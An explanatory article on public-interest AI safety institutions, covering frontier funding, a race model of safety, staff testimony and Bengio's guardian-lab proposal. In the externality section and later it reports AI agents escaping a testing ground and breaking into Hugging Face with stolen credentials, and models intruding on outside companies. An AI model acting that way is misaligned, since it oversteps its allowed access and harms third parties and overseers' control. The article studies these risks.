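# Public-interest AI safety institutions as alternatives to profit-driven AI projects

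## What makes an AI safety institution a public-interest one

A public-interest AI safety institution builds or tests artificial intelligence, or funds work on it, with public safety as its binding purpose and no owners entitled to profit. A few already exist. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, and LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is designing an AI system meant to stop other systems from doing harm. Others are still proposals, including an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Some advocates want such bodies to replace the companies that now build advanced AI, but more want them to act as a counterweight to those companies, with people who understand the technology and don't depend on selling it.

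### Who builds frontier AI, and with whose money

A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Companies working alone built 87 of them and universities working alone built one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The list does not include every model, but no plausible change in how models are chosen would close the gap between companies and universities.

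Profit-driven AI companies get their money from customers and investors. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as the largest such sale in history. According to Anthropic (2026), that sale and a private one on the same day raised about $119.5 billion before costs, all but about $2 billion of which went to the company. Google, Microsoft and five chip makers, including NVIDIA, invested $26 billion of the total. OpenAI was still raising money privately in October, when it was seeking roughly $30 billion and reported annualized revenue of $50 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*, which cites Reuters. Google DeepMind has no outside investors of its own because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's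 parent company.

### Compute, open weights, agents and AGI

Much of that money buys compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, all of which require skilled people. During training, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does well on a very large body of data. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre. Deployment, when many copies of the finished model run at once for users, also takes chips.

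A public body can get some of the inputs to AI more easily than others. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, as Sastry and his co-authors stress, whereas chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers. A new laboratory can read published research for free, but it has to buy or borrow the machines. The amount of computing power it needs also keeps rising. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute is equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 data-centre chips and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would lose more than two-thirds of its share of the world total every year.

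An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. This was the most common arrangement among the notable models of 2025. Outside testers can examine an open-weight model without asking anyone, but the developer cannot recall it if they find something alarming. The developer can change or withdraw a closed model at any time, but testers depend on the developer or a law for access. Publishing a model's weights does not reveal its training code, which developers withheld for 80 of the 95 notable models.

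Agentic AI pursues goals by acting in the world. It might browse websites, write and run programs, send messages or spend money, choosing each step based on the previous one. Non-agentic AI only answers questions or makes predictions. The same model can be used in either way, because a developer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by connecting it to software tools and letting it run repeatedly towards a goal.

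Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that the term has no agreed definition. OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, Google as parity with people at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft as matching human performance at all tasks. Academic definitions put more weight on how well a system learns and adapts in unfamiliar conditions. Fletcher and Khan regard the companies' definitions as political instruments that steer what outsiders measure. A public institution with "safe AGI" in its charter would therefore have to specify which definition it meant, or leave the choice to whoever ran it later.

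### Four questions

People call an institution "public" for different reasons, and arguments about AI bodies often go wrong because two speakers have different reasons in mind. Four separate questions help:

- Who pays for it? The money may come from taxpayers, donors, customers, investors or the firms the body oversees.
- Who owns it? What matters most is whether anyone may take a share of its profits or of the proceeds if it is sold.
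- Who decides? This covers who appoints and dismisses the directors, who approves the budget, and who can order a release or stop one.
- What purpose binds it? An aim on a website binds nobody. An aim in a statute, charter or treaty binds to the extent that a court, a parliament or a public official can act when the body departs from it.

Whether a body meets the definition depends only on its ownership and purpose, but its funding and control strongly affect how long it keeps that purpose. Capture, in which a body meant to serve the public comes to serve those it oversees or those who fund it, usually happens through funding or control. Founders who worry about capture can add a mission lock, a legal or financial arrangement that makes the purpose hard to change.

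An institution's ownership, funding, control and purpose can combine in almost any way. Investors own Anthropic and can profit from it, yet it is a public benefit corporation. *Our structure*, OpenAI's account of its own business, explains that such a company must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. Governments can also fund a body without running it. Canada and Germany have promised money to LawZero, which Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, describes as a non-profit start-up rather than as an arm of either state. A ministry can also own a laboratory and give it a purpose unrelated to safety.

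Four hard cases put the definition to work.

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls a company. It appoints every director of OpenAI's business, though it held only 26% of the shares when the present structure took effect in October 2025. Bracy (2026), a critic of the arrangement, notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell all its shares and keep control of the board. The business does not meet the definition because its shareholders can profit. The foundation has no shareholders, but its stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, is wider than safety, so it is at best a borderline case.

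The government funds, owns and controls a state weapons laboratory, and nobody profits from it, so it is clearly public on three of the questions. It fails the question of purpose because it exists to give one state a military advantage, even if its engineers take great care to prevent accidents.

A non-profit funded by the firms it examines meets the definition if its charter commits it to public safety and it has no owners. Its weakness is that the firms can stop paying after an unwelcome finding, so a reader of its reports would want to know how many firms contribute and whether any of them can leave.

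A publicly funded and controlled project that builds an ordinary chatbot for national industry does not qualify, however careful its engineering, because its aim is competitiveness. It would qualify only if its founding rules put safety ahead of competitiveness when the two conflict, for instance by requiring it to withhold a useful model that had failed a safety test.

### What such a body might do

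The definition leaves open what the institution does all day. Proposals mention six main functions, and a single body could take on several:

- Building guardian AI, meaning systems that detect, block or counter harmful actions by other AI systems. A guardian might check each action that an agent proposes before the action goes ahead, or find and repair weaknesses in software before an attacker does. The threat that advocates have most in mind is rogue AI, an AI system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person intended it. An institution with this as its main task is a guardian lab.
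- Building general AI under public control. The body trains models of the same broad kind as the companies' and decides for itself who may use them, and for what.
- Testing company models. Staff try to draw out dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, or dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving a supervisor, and report to the developer, the government or the public.
- Funding research, with grants and also with compute, which university groups often lack.
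- Investigating accidents. After something has gone wrong, investigators collect the records, interview those involved, work out the causes and recommend changes.
- Inspecting. A tester examines a model; an inspector examines the organisation, going into offices and data centres to see whether a company or a country is keeping to the rules. That takes a power of entry under a law or a treaty.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) drew up a similar list for international bodies, adding functions such as setting standards, building scientific consensus and spreading access to AI. They judged that setting standards and building consensus would serve safe development, but gave safety research, building frontier AI and monitoring compliance only a "maybe". The team included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who may have had reasons to be unenthusiastic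 about a public competitor, but their doubts also covered functions that would not compete with a company.

Ho and colleagues identify different difficulties for different functions. An international safety research project might struggle to get access to companies' models, and it might draw safety researchers away from where frontier systems are being built. A body that develops and distributes advanced AI has to deal with technology that can be used for harm as easily as for good. For standards and monitoring, it is hard to persuade states to take part and to keep rules current as the risks change.

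An objection to one function often doesn't apply to another. If no government will match the companies' spending on compute, that is a serious problem for a public laboratory that wants to train general AI at the frontier, but much less of one for an accident investigator, which mainly needs legal access to records and people who can interpret them. The fear that a public project would add another competitor to a dangerous race applies to the builder of general AI, and perhaps to a guardian lab whose defensive system turns out to be good at attack, but hardly to a body that gives grants. Lack of access to company models hampers a tester far more than a laboratory that trains its own. Some objections apply to nearly all of these institutions, since any that needs people who understand frontier models has to compete with the companies' salaries, and any is vulnerable to capture.

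### Where the idea came from

The best-known early version came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had sold an AI start-up to Uber. In a 2017 opinion piece for The New York Times, which Asharq Al-Awsat republished, he called for what became known as a "CERN for AI". Marcus argued that university laboratories were too small for the hard problems. Teaching a machine to read, for example, required advances in parsing sentences, representing knowledge and drawing inferences, each of which could occupy one laboratory for a lifetime. Corporate laboratories were large enough, but the pressure of quarterly results pushed them towards narrow tasks such as placing advertisements. CERN had thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, and it shared its results with the world. He thought an international mission to teach machines to read could do the same and make AI "a public good". He considered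 OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, tiny by comparison.

Marcus thought corporate research was unlikely to produce major breakthroughs, but within a few years companies had built language models that read and summarise text well, the task Marcus had reserved for the public mission. In 2023, Marcus wrote that the original concern had been AI for medicine, not safety, and restated the argument to say that some problems, including safety, are too complex for individual laboratories and too unprofitable for large companies. This version does not depend on the failed forecast. Companies had a reason to build machines that read because customers will pay for them, but whether they have as good a reason to make those machines safe is a separate question.

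By then others were making related proposals. In April 2023 Marcus and the researcher Anka Reuel had called for a neutral, non-profit international agency for AI. The same year Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, proposed a network of non-profit laboratories to build defences against rogue AI. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to Bengio's own non-profit laboratory, LawZero (LawZero, 2026). Anthropic's share sale two months later raised about 400 times as much, even counting each Canadian dollar as a US dollar.

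## The argument that profit conflicts with safety

Most proposals for public-interest AI safety institutions rest on a claim about companies: a firm that competes for customers and investors will take fewer precautions than the public would want, even if the people who work there are conscientious. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Making an AI system safe costs time and money.
2. Much of the benefit goes to people who are not the company's customers and do not pay for it.
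3. A company that slows down to work on safety loses ground to rivals that don't.
4. Companies therefore supply less safety than the public would choose.
5. A body with no owners entitled to profit would supply more.

The last step is the most open to doubt, because a company may hurry for reasons other than profit, and a public body may have the same reasons.

### Costs, externalities and public goods

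Some safety work pays for itself, because customers buy more from a developer whose models follow instructions and leave their files alone. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have claimed that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem to do what users intend more often. Nolan notes that the consequences can be worse when a powerful model does something users did not intend.

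Other precautions are expensive and attract few customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that developers protect models that can automate AI research from theft, even by leading states. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that even the company's current, lower level of protection took a lot of effort. Testing also delays the release of finished models, which earn no revenue until then.

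An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. A factory that dumps waste into a river pays for its coal but not for the fish it kills downstream, so it pollutes more than it would if it had to pay for both. AI companies have already produced a small example. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing ground (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information for a task. Anthropic's models also broke into outside companies during internal testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

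The damage at Hugging Face was minimal, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

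Safety also has features of a public good. One person can use a public good, such as street lighting, without leaving less for others, and the supplier can't easily withhold it from people who don't pay. An AI company that lowers the chance of catastrophe protects its competitors' customers as much as its own, and rivals can copy a published safety method for free. Private suppliers tend to provide too little of a public good because they can't charge most of the people who benefit.

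Companies also benefit from good safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which a company known for good practices attracts better recruits, and its competitors then copy the practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the firms they turned down, and says those firms almost always take more interest in it afterwards. This incentive works best for precautions that outsiders can see. A recruit is unlikely to know, for example, how long a company tested a model that it used only internally.

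### Whether rivals punish delay

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. In it, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

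Williams and Freund point out that the promise had always been weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. They regret the loss of the commitment, since a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, but they accept the company's reasoning about competitors and prefer an honest policy to one nobody would follow. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* is harsher, describing a vicious circle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to weaken its commitments again.

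Employees of several companies made the same complaint jointly in July 2026, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories on launch day, and Nolan put the number above 1,300 by September. The letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but does not ask for an immediate slowdown.

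Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The comparison fits only if delay hurts a company enough, and some evidence suggests that companies can withstand short delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. A few months later, Anthropic held the record share sale described above. However, the government also made OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, delay the full release of GPT-5.6, so OpenAI could not take full advantage of the suspension. A company that stopped alone for a year would be in a very different position, and no frontier company has tried it.

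### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the worry about rivals as a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

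The spread μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping them. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

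Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the AI would succeed with probability *s* whoever built it. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
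- In the races it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. That costs ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*. Rearranging gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*),

with a cap at 1, since no team can be more than completely safe. At this point, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. With μ = 1, the formula gives these results:

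| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster (1 − *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a public laboratory that joins two companies in the race and wants to win as badly as they do raises the chance of disaster from 1/2 to 2/3. To bring it back to 1/2, enmity among all three would have to fall from 1 to 2/3. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology, building trust and agreeing on common aims could reduce enmity. They also favour mergers. A public project that absorbed one of the companies would keep the number of teams at two.

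The paper does not cover a public laboratory whose charter requires full precautions, but its assumptions are enough to work out what would happen. In a race between two companies and such a laboratory, with μ and *e* both equal to 1, the laboratory keeps its safety at 1 whatever the companies do. If each company's safety is *s*, the laboratory wins with probability *s*³/3, and the companies settle where 2*s* + *s*³/3 = 1, which makes *s* about 0.48. The laboratory's precautions slow it down so much that it wins only about 4% of the time. The extra competition makes the companies slightly less careful, and the overall chance of disaster stays at almost exactly one-half.

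More information can make the race more dangerous. If every team knows the capabilities of all the others, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With two teams, and μ and *e* again equal to 1, the chance of disaster is then two-thirds instead of one-half. This complicates the case for testing institutes, because rivals can learn from published results how close they are to each other. But the calculations assume that teams can't make agreements. Real companies might make them, and they would need some of the same information to check that their rivals were complying.

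The model also leaves out regulators, courts and other things that matter when choosing an institution. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, although in practice some of them improve the product. Teams cannot share their safety methods, which is one of the main things a public laboratory could do. Only the winner can cause a disaster, which excludes accidents during the race, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

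The model also leaves out profit. The teams cut corners on safety because each would rather win than see a rival win, and they would do the same if they were all charities. The model supports the claim that rivalry reduces safety, but it gives no reason to think that removing profit-seeking owners would help.

### What company staff reported in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Nolan, Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

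Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

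Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's, and wants companies to disclose how fast their capabilities are growing, report near misses and submit to independent assessment. Mrinank Sharma, who had quit Anthropic earlier, in February, similarly said that the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026).

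OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers is harder to interpret. It dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading its written working. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email, through access that an executive had granted for recruiting, and says she reported it within minutes.

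They urged OpenAI to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and keep its promise to place independent safety auditors inside the company.

OpenAI gives a different account. CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) that the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Chan, the company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no specifics. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni believed that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

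Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, including weaknesses in its security, and may dismiss people who mishandle them. But if Korbak described the reason correctly, OpenAI was also deciding how its staff could talk to the evaluator investigating its accident, while it had a commercial interest in a mild report.

The testimony is good evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure to hurry. It is weaker evidence of how much safety the companies supply, partly because those who resign publicly are likely to be among the most worried. Hubinger and Marks are harder to discount because they still worked for the company they were criticising. Even so, the lack of a plan for superintelligence may be due more to the difficulty of the problem, which a non-profit would also face, than to the size of the safety budget.

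### The case for the companies

Frontier companies do much of the leading safety research and are well placed to do it because they have the models. Amodei argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world, but that researchers can now learn a great deal from studying current models. Even Yoshua Bengio, while urging employees to leave these companies, concedes that those who stay have far more information and resources than the public.

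Anthropic published the first framework of its kind for managing catastrophic risks in 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, and say that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is roughly the race to the top that Amodei describes, although many of the other companies' frameworks could become weaker now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause.

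Accidents also cost companies money and damage their reputations. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios, and PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. A firm preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid more bad publicity of this kind. Yet Nolan also reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August, within weeks of the incident.

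The companies' leaders even asked for a slowdown. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Amodei then proposed a plan in three steps:

- Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
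- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. If these people mean what they say, it is hard to call them indifferent to safety. Their request is also strong evidence that a company loses ground to its rivals if it delays, since one that could safely slow down alone would not need the others to join in.

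Karpf doubts that such people should set the terms. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote, and argues that the industry should not police itself even if Amodei's concern is sincere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, made the more specific charge that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. This criticism is more damaging than doubts about motives, because a company that merely wanted its rivals to face the same costs would have good reason to welcome an audit that applied to all of them.

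### Whether a body without owners would do better

On 8 October, Bengio (2026) told researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that the heads of these companies face real constraints from shareholders, profit incentives and the AI race. He argued that safety work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship, and that this work was not slowing the companies down enough. He invited those who put safety first to leave for organizations such as his own LawZero, which he wrote does not answer to shareholders.

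Bengio was recruiting, so his appeal to company employees is partly an advertisement. If the most careful employees leave, the companies will probably become less careful, at least for a while, and Benton describes former colleagues who fear that less conscientious people would replace them. Leaving reduces the overall risk only if these employees can do more to reduce it from outside the companies than from inside. That is far from certain for someone whose work depends on access to unreleased models. Someone designing an independent safeguard, or testing several companies' models, may lose less by leaving.

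Removing the owners changes some decisions because nobody can demand a return on investment. The institution can publish a useful method without considering whether a competitor will profit from it, shelve a dangerous model without disappointing shareholders, and work for years on something that no customer will buy. This is the standard economic argument for publicly funding a public good, and it is a strong one for safety research.

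The case is much weaker where rivalry is the problem. Marks named fear of less responsible competitors alongside commercial pressure, and Coxon attributed much of Anthropic's haste to its belief that it should get there first because others would be worse. A non-profit laboratory or a government could believe the same about itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that competition between the United States and China could weaken both safety practices and their regulation, and could end with people losing control of AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A state laboratory under ministers who thought this way would be under pressure to hurry even without shareholders, and governments have other conflicts of interest too.

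The argument that profit conflicts with safety most strongly supports public-interest institutions that produce what companies undersupply, such as safety methods that anyone may use, defences for people who are not customers, and independent tests. It gives little support to a public laboratory trying to reach AGI first.

### Regulation, liability and agreements between companies

If the problem is that companies don't pay for all the harm they cause, making them pay might be a simpler remedy than founding a new laboratory. Under liability law, victims can sue for damages, so a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm. Liability could work fairly well for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where there was an identifiable victim and investigators could trace the agents to their developer.

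Legal liability works less well as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic's valuation might approach $2 trillion. That would in principle cover the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei feared from a botnet, though paying it would probably ruin the company. Once the damage exceeds the company's worth, its owners have nothing more to lose, and after the catastrophe that Hubinger worries about there would be no one left to sue. Victims would also have to prove which system had harmed them. This could be difficult if the system had spread across many computers or come from an open-weight model.

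Regulation deals more directly with the penalty for delay. In the race model, a rule that fixed the same high level of safety for every team would lower all their scores equally and leave each team's chance of winning unchanged. In practice, Karpf argues, the direction of a technology depends on what the rules reward and punish. Anthropic says in its own policy that third-party oversight of all the relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. Williams and Freund reply that if Anthropic believes this, it should have been pressing harder for strong regulation.

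The laws in force when the chiefs made their appeal had not gone that far. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement by the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe", and called on the companies to work together. Their statement is notable because lawmakers would normally defend laws they had just passed as sufficient. Policymakers elsewhere were divided over Amodei's appeal, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, and Bengio did not expect enough regulation in time.

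Companies could also agree to slow down, but competition law may prevent this. Antitrust rules exist to stop rivals from jointly restricting output, and a shared pause on new models closely resembles that. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from useful cooperation. He lists forms it might take, including testing each other's models, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, pooling compute for safety work, and pausing when a model crosses an agreed danger threshold. New legislation or official guidance could clarify which of these are lawful. Benton likewise says that legal cover is missing, along with political will.

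These remedies would remove part of the case for a public laboratory that builds AI. If every company had to meet the same demanding standard and could share what it learned without fear of prosecution, the race would give companies less reason to cut corners. But regulation would still require independent checks. Without them, a regulator would have to trust test results from the firms it was supposed to restrain. Courts would need experts to explain why a model had failed, and companies that had agreed to pause would want proof that their rivals had stopped. METR, a non-profit, already does some of this work. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would also require outside testing, so regulation strong enough to replace a public laboratory would probably increase the need for public testers.

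## The proposal for a network of guardian labs

Regulation, liability and agreements between companies are meant to keep anyone from building a dangerous AI system. In case someone builds one anyway, *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), an article in the Journal of Democracy, proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments. Their only mission would be to develop AI that could defend people against a rogue AI system.

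### The Plan B argument

Bengio wrote that humanity needs a "Plan B" in case regulation fails. In steps, his argument goes like this:

1. Regulation will make rogue AI less likely but will not prevent every case.
2. One case could be so catastrophic that even a tiny chance of it is unacceptable.
3. A rogue AI may outthink people.
4. To stop it, defenders will need AI of comparable ability.
5. AI that capable is dangerous if its makers misuse it or lose control of it.
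6. Only a body that the public has good reason to trust should therefore build it.

Regulation will almost certainly have gaps. Bengio expects some countries to have weak rules, some companies and armed forces to skimp on safety, and criminals to ignore the law. The rules may also come too late, because nobody yet knows the best way to evaluate the worst risks. According to The Logic, he has since added that regulators lack the expertise to police the most advanced models, though his remedy was more regulation, in the form of compulsory assessment by independent auditors or insurers.

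The claim that defenders need equally capable AI is weaker. Bengio imagines millions of computer viruses, coordinated in a way no human team could manage, and thinks it logical to counter an enemy smarter than people with AI that is also smarter than people. But patched software and offline backups work against clever attackers too. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States put resilience and avoiding disaster first, whatever course AGI takes. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three emergency measures: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet and specialised "tool" AI. The pulse and the shutdown would hurt a great many people. A specialised tool might do less damage, and it would not have to match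 the rogue AI at everything. Somebody would still have to build the tool, so this alternative weakens the case for a superhuman guardian more than the case for guardian labs.

Defenders could also borrow capable AI from the companies. When Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, Canada, Japan, the European Union and other governments sought access to it to prevent attacks, according to Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026). The fact that a company in another country decided who could have this defensive AI is some of the best recent evidence that it matters who builds the guardian.

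This does not mean that the builder must be a non-profit. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let corporations develop AGI under stronger governance and government rules, with shareholders worldwide. That would spread ownership and make it easier to raise money, but it would leave the commercial pressure in place. Non-profit status does not guarantee freedom from that pressure either. Bengio conceded in an opinion piece, *For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point of failure*, that investors had gained a great deal of influence at OpenAI.

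### How each feature answers a failure

Most features of the design guard against a specific way a powerful defensive AI could go wrong. A company might shift its focus from defence to sales. Its investors would want a larger market share, so it would hide discoveries from rivals. It would also be tempted to build AI that acts autonomously, which has far more commercial uses. Bengio therefore wants the labs to be non-profit, though he admits that a for-profit organisation could probably raise money faster. He told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that nobody should mix making money with defending humanity, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

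The labs would be independent of government, even though governments would supply most of the money, because a government might use the AI against another country, a trading rival or its own political opponents. Bengio wants democracies to negotiate the funding together so that they can agree to rule out such uses. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends joint government funding for a related body, a watchdog for loss of control of AI. The watchdog's most natural funders, philanthropists, are concentrated in the United States and Britain, and it would tend to adopt their view of the risks if they paid for it.

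LawZero's funding shows how national aims can come with public money. The organisation says its non-profit structure insulates it from market and government pressures. Yet Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed its work as a way to strengthen "sovereign AI capacity" and build AI "on Canadian terms", as Riehl (2026) reports for BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions possible cooperation with LawZero alongside a promise of "shared economic benefit". Neither statement is improper, but a government that funds LawZero to build national capability may later ask to use that capability.

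Bengio wants labs in many countries in case a single laboratory, or the country it is in, fails, and so that no one government controls the most advanced AI. Another reason is that computer viruses cross borders and governments would have to deploy the defences together. Bengio (2023) also told the Senate, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, that one central laboratory would probably be less efficient than several with independent and diverse research directions. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, a submission to a US advisory committee, he suggested the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as possible members.

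*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution instead of a network, with a worldwide ban on advanced AI development by anyone else. If the ban held, that institution would have no rivals to keep up with, whereas Bengio's network has to work while others continue to develop advanced AI.

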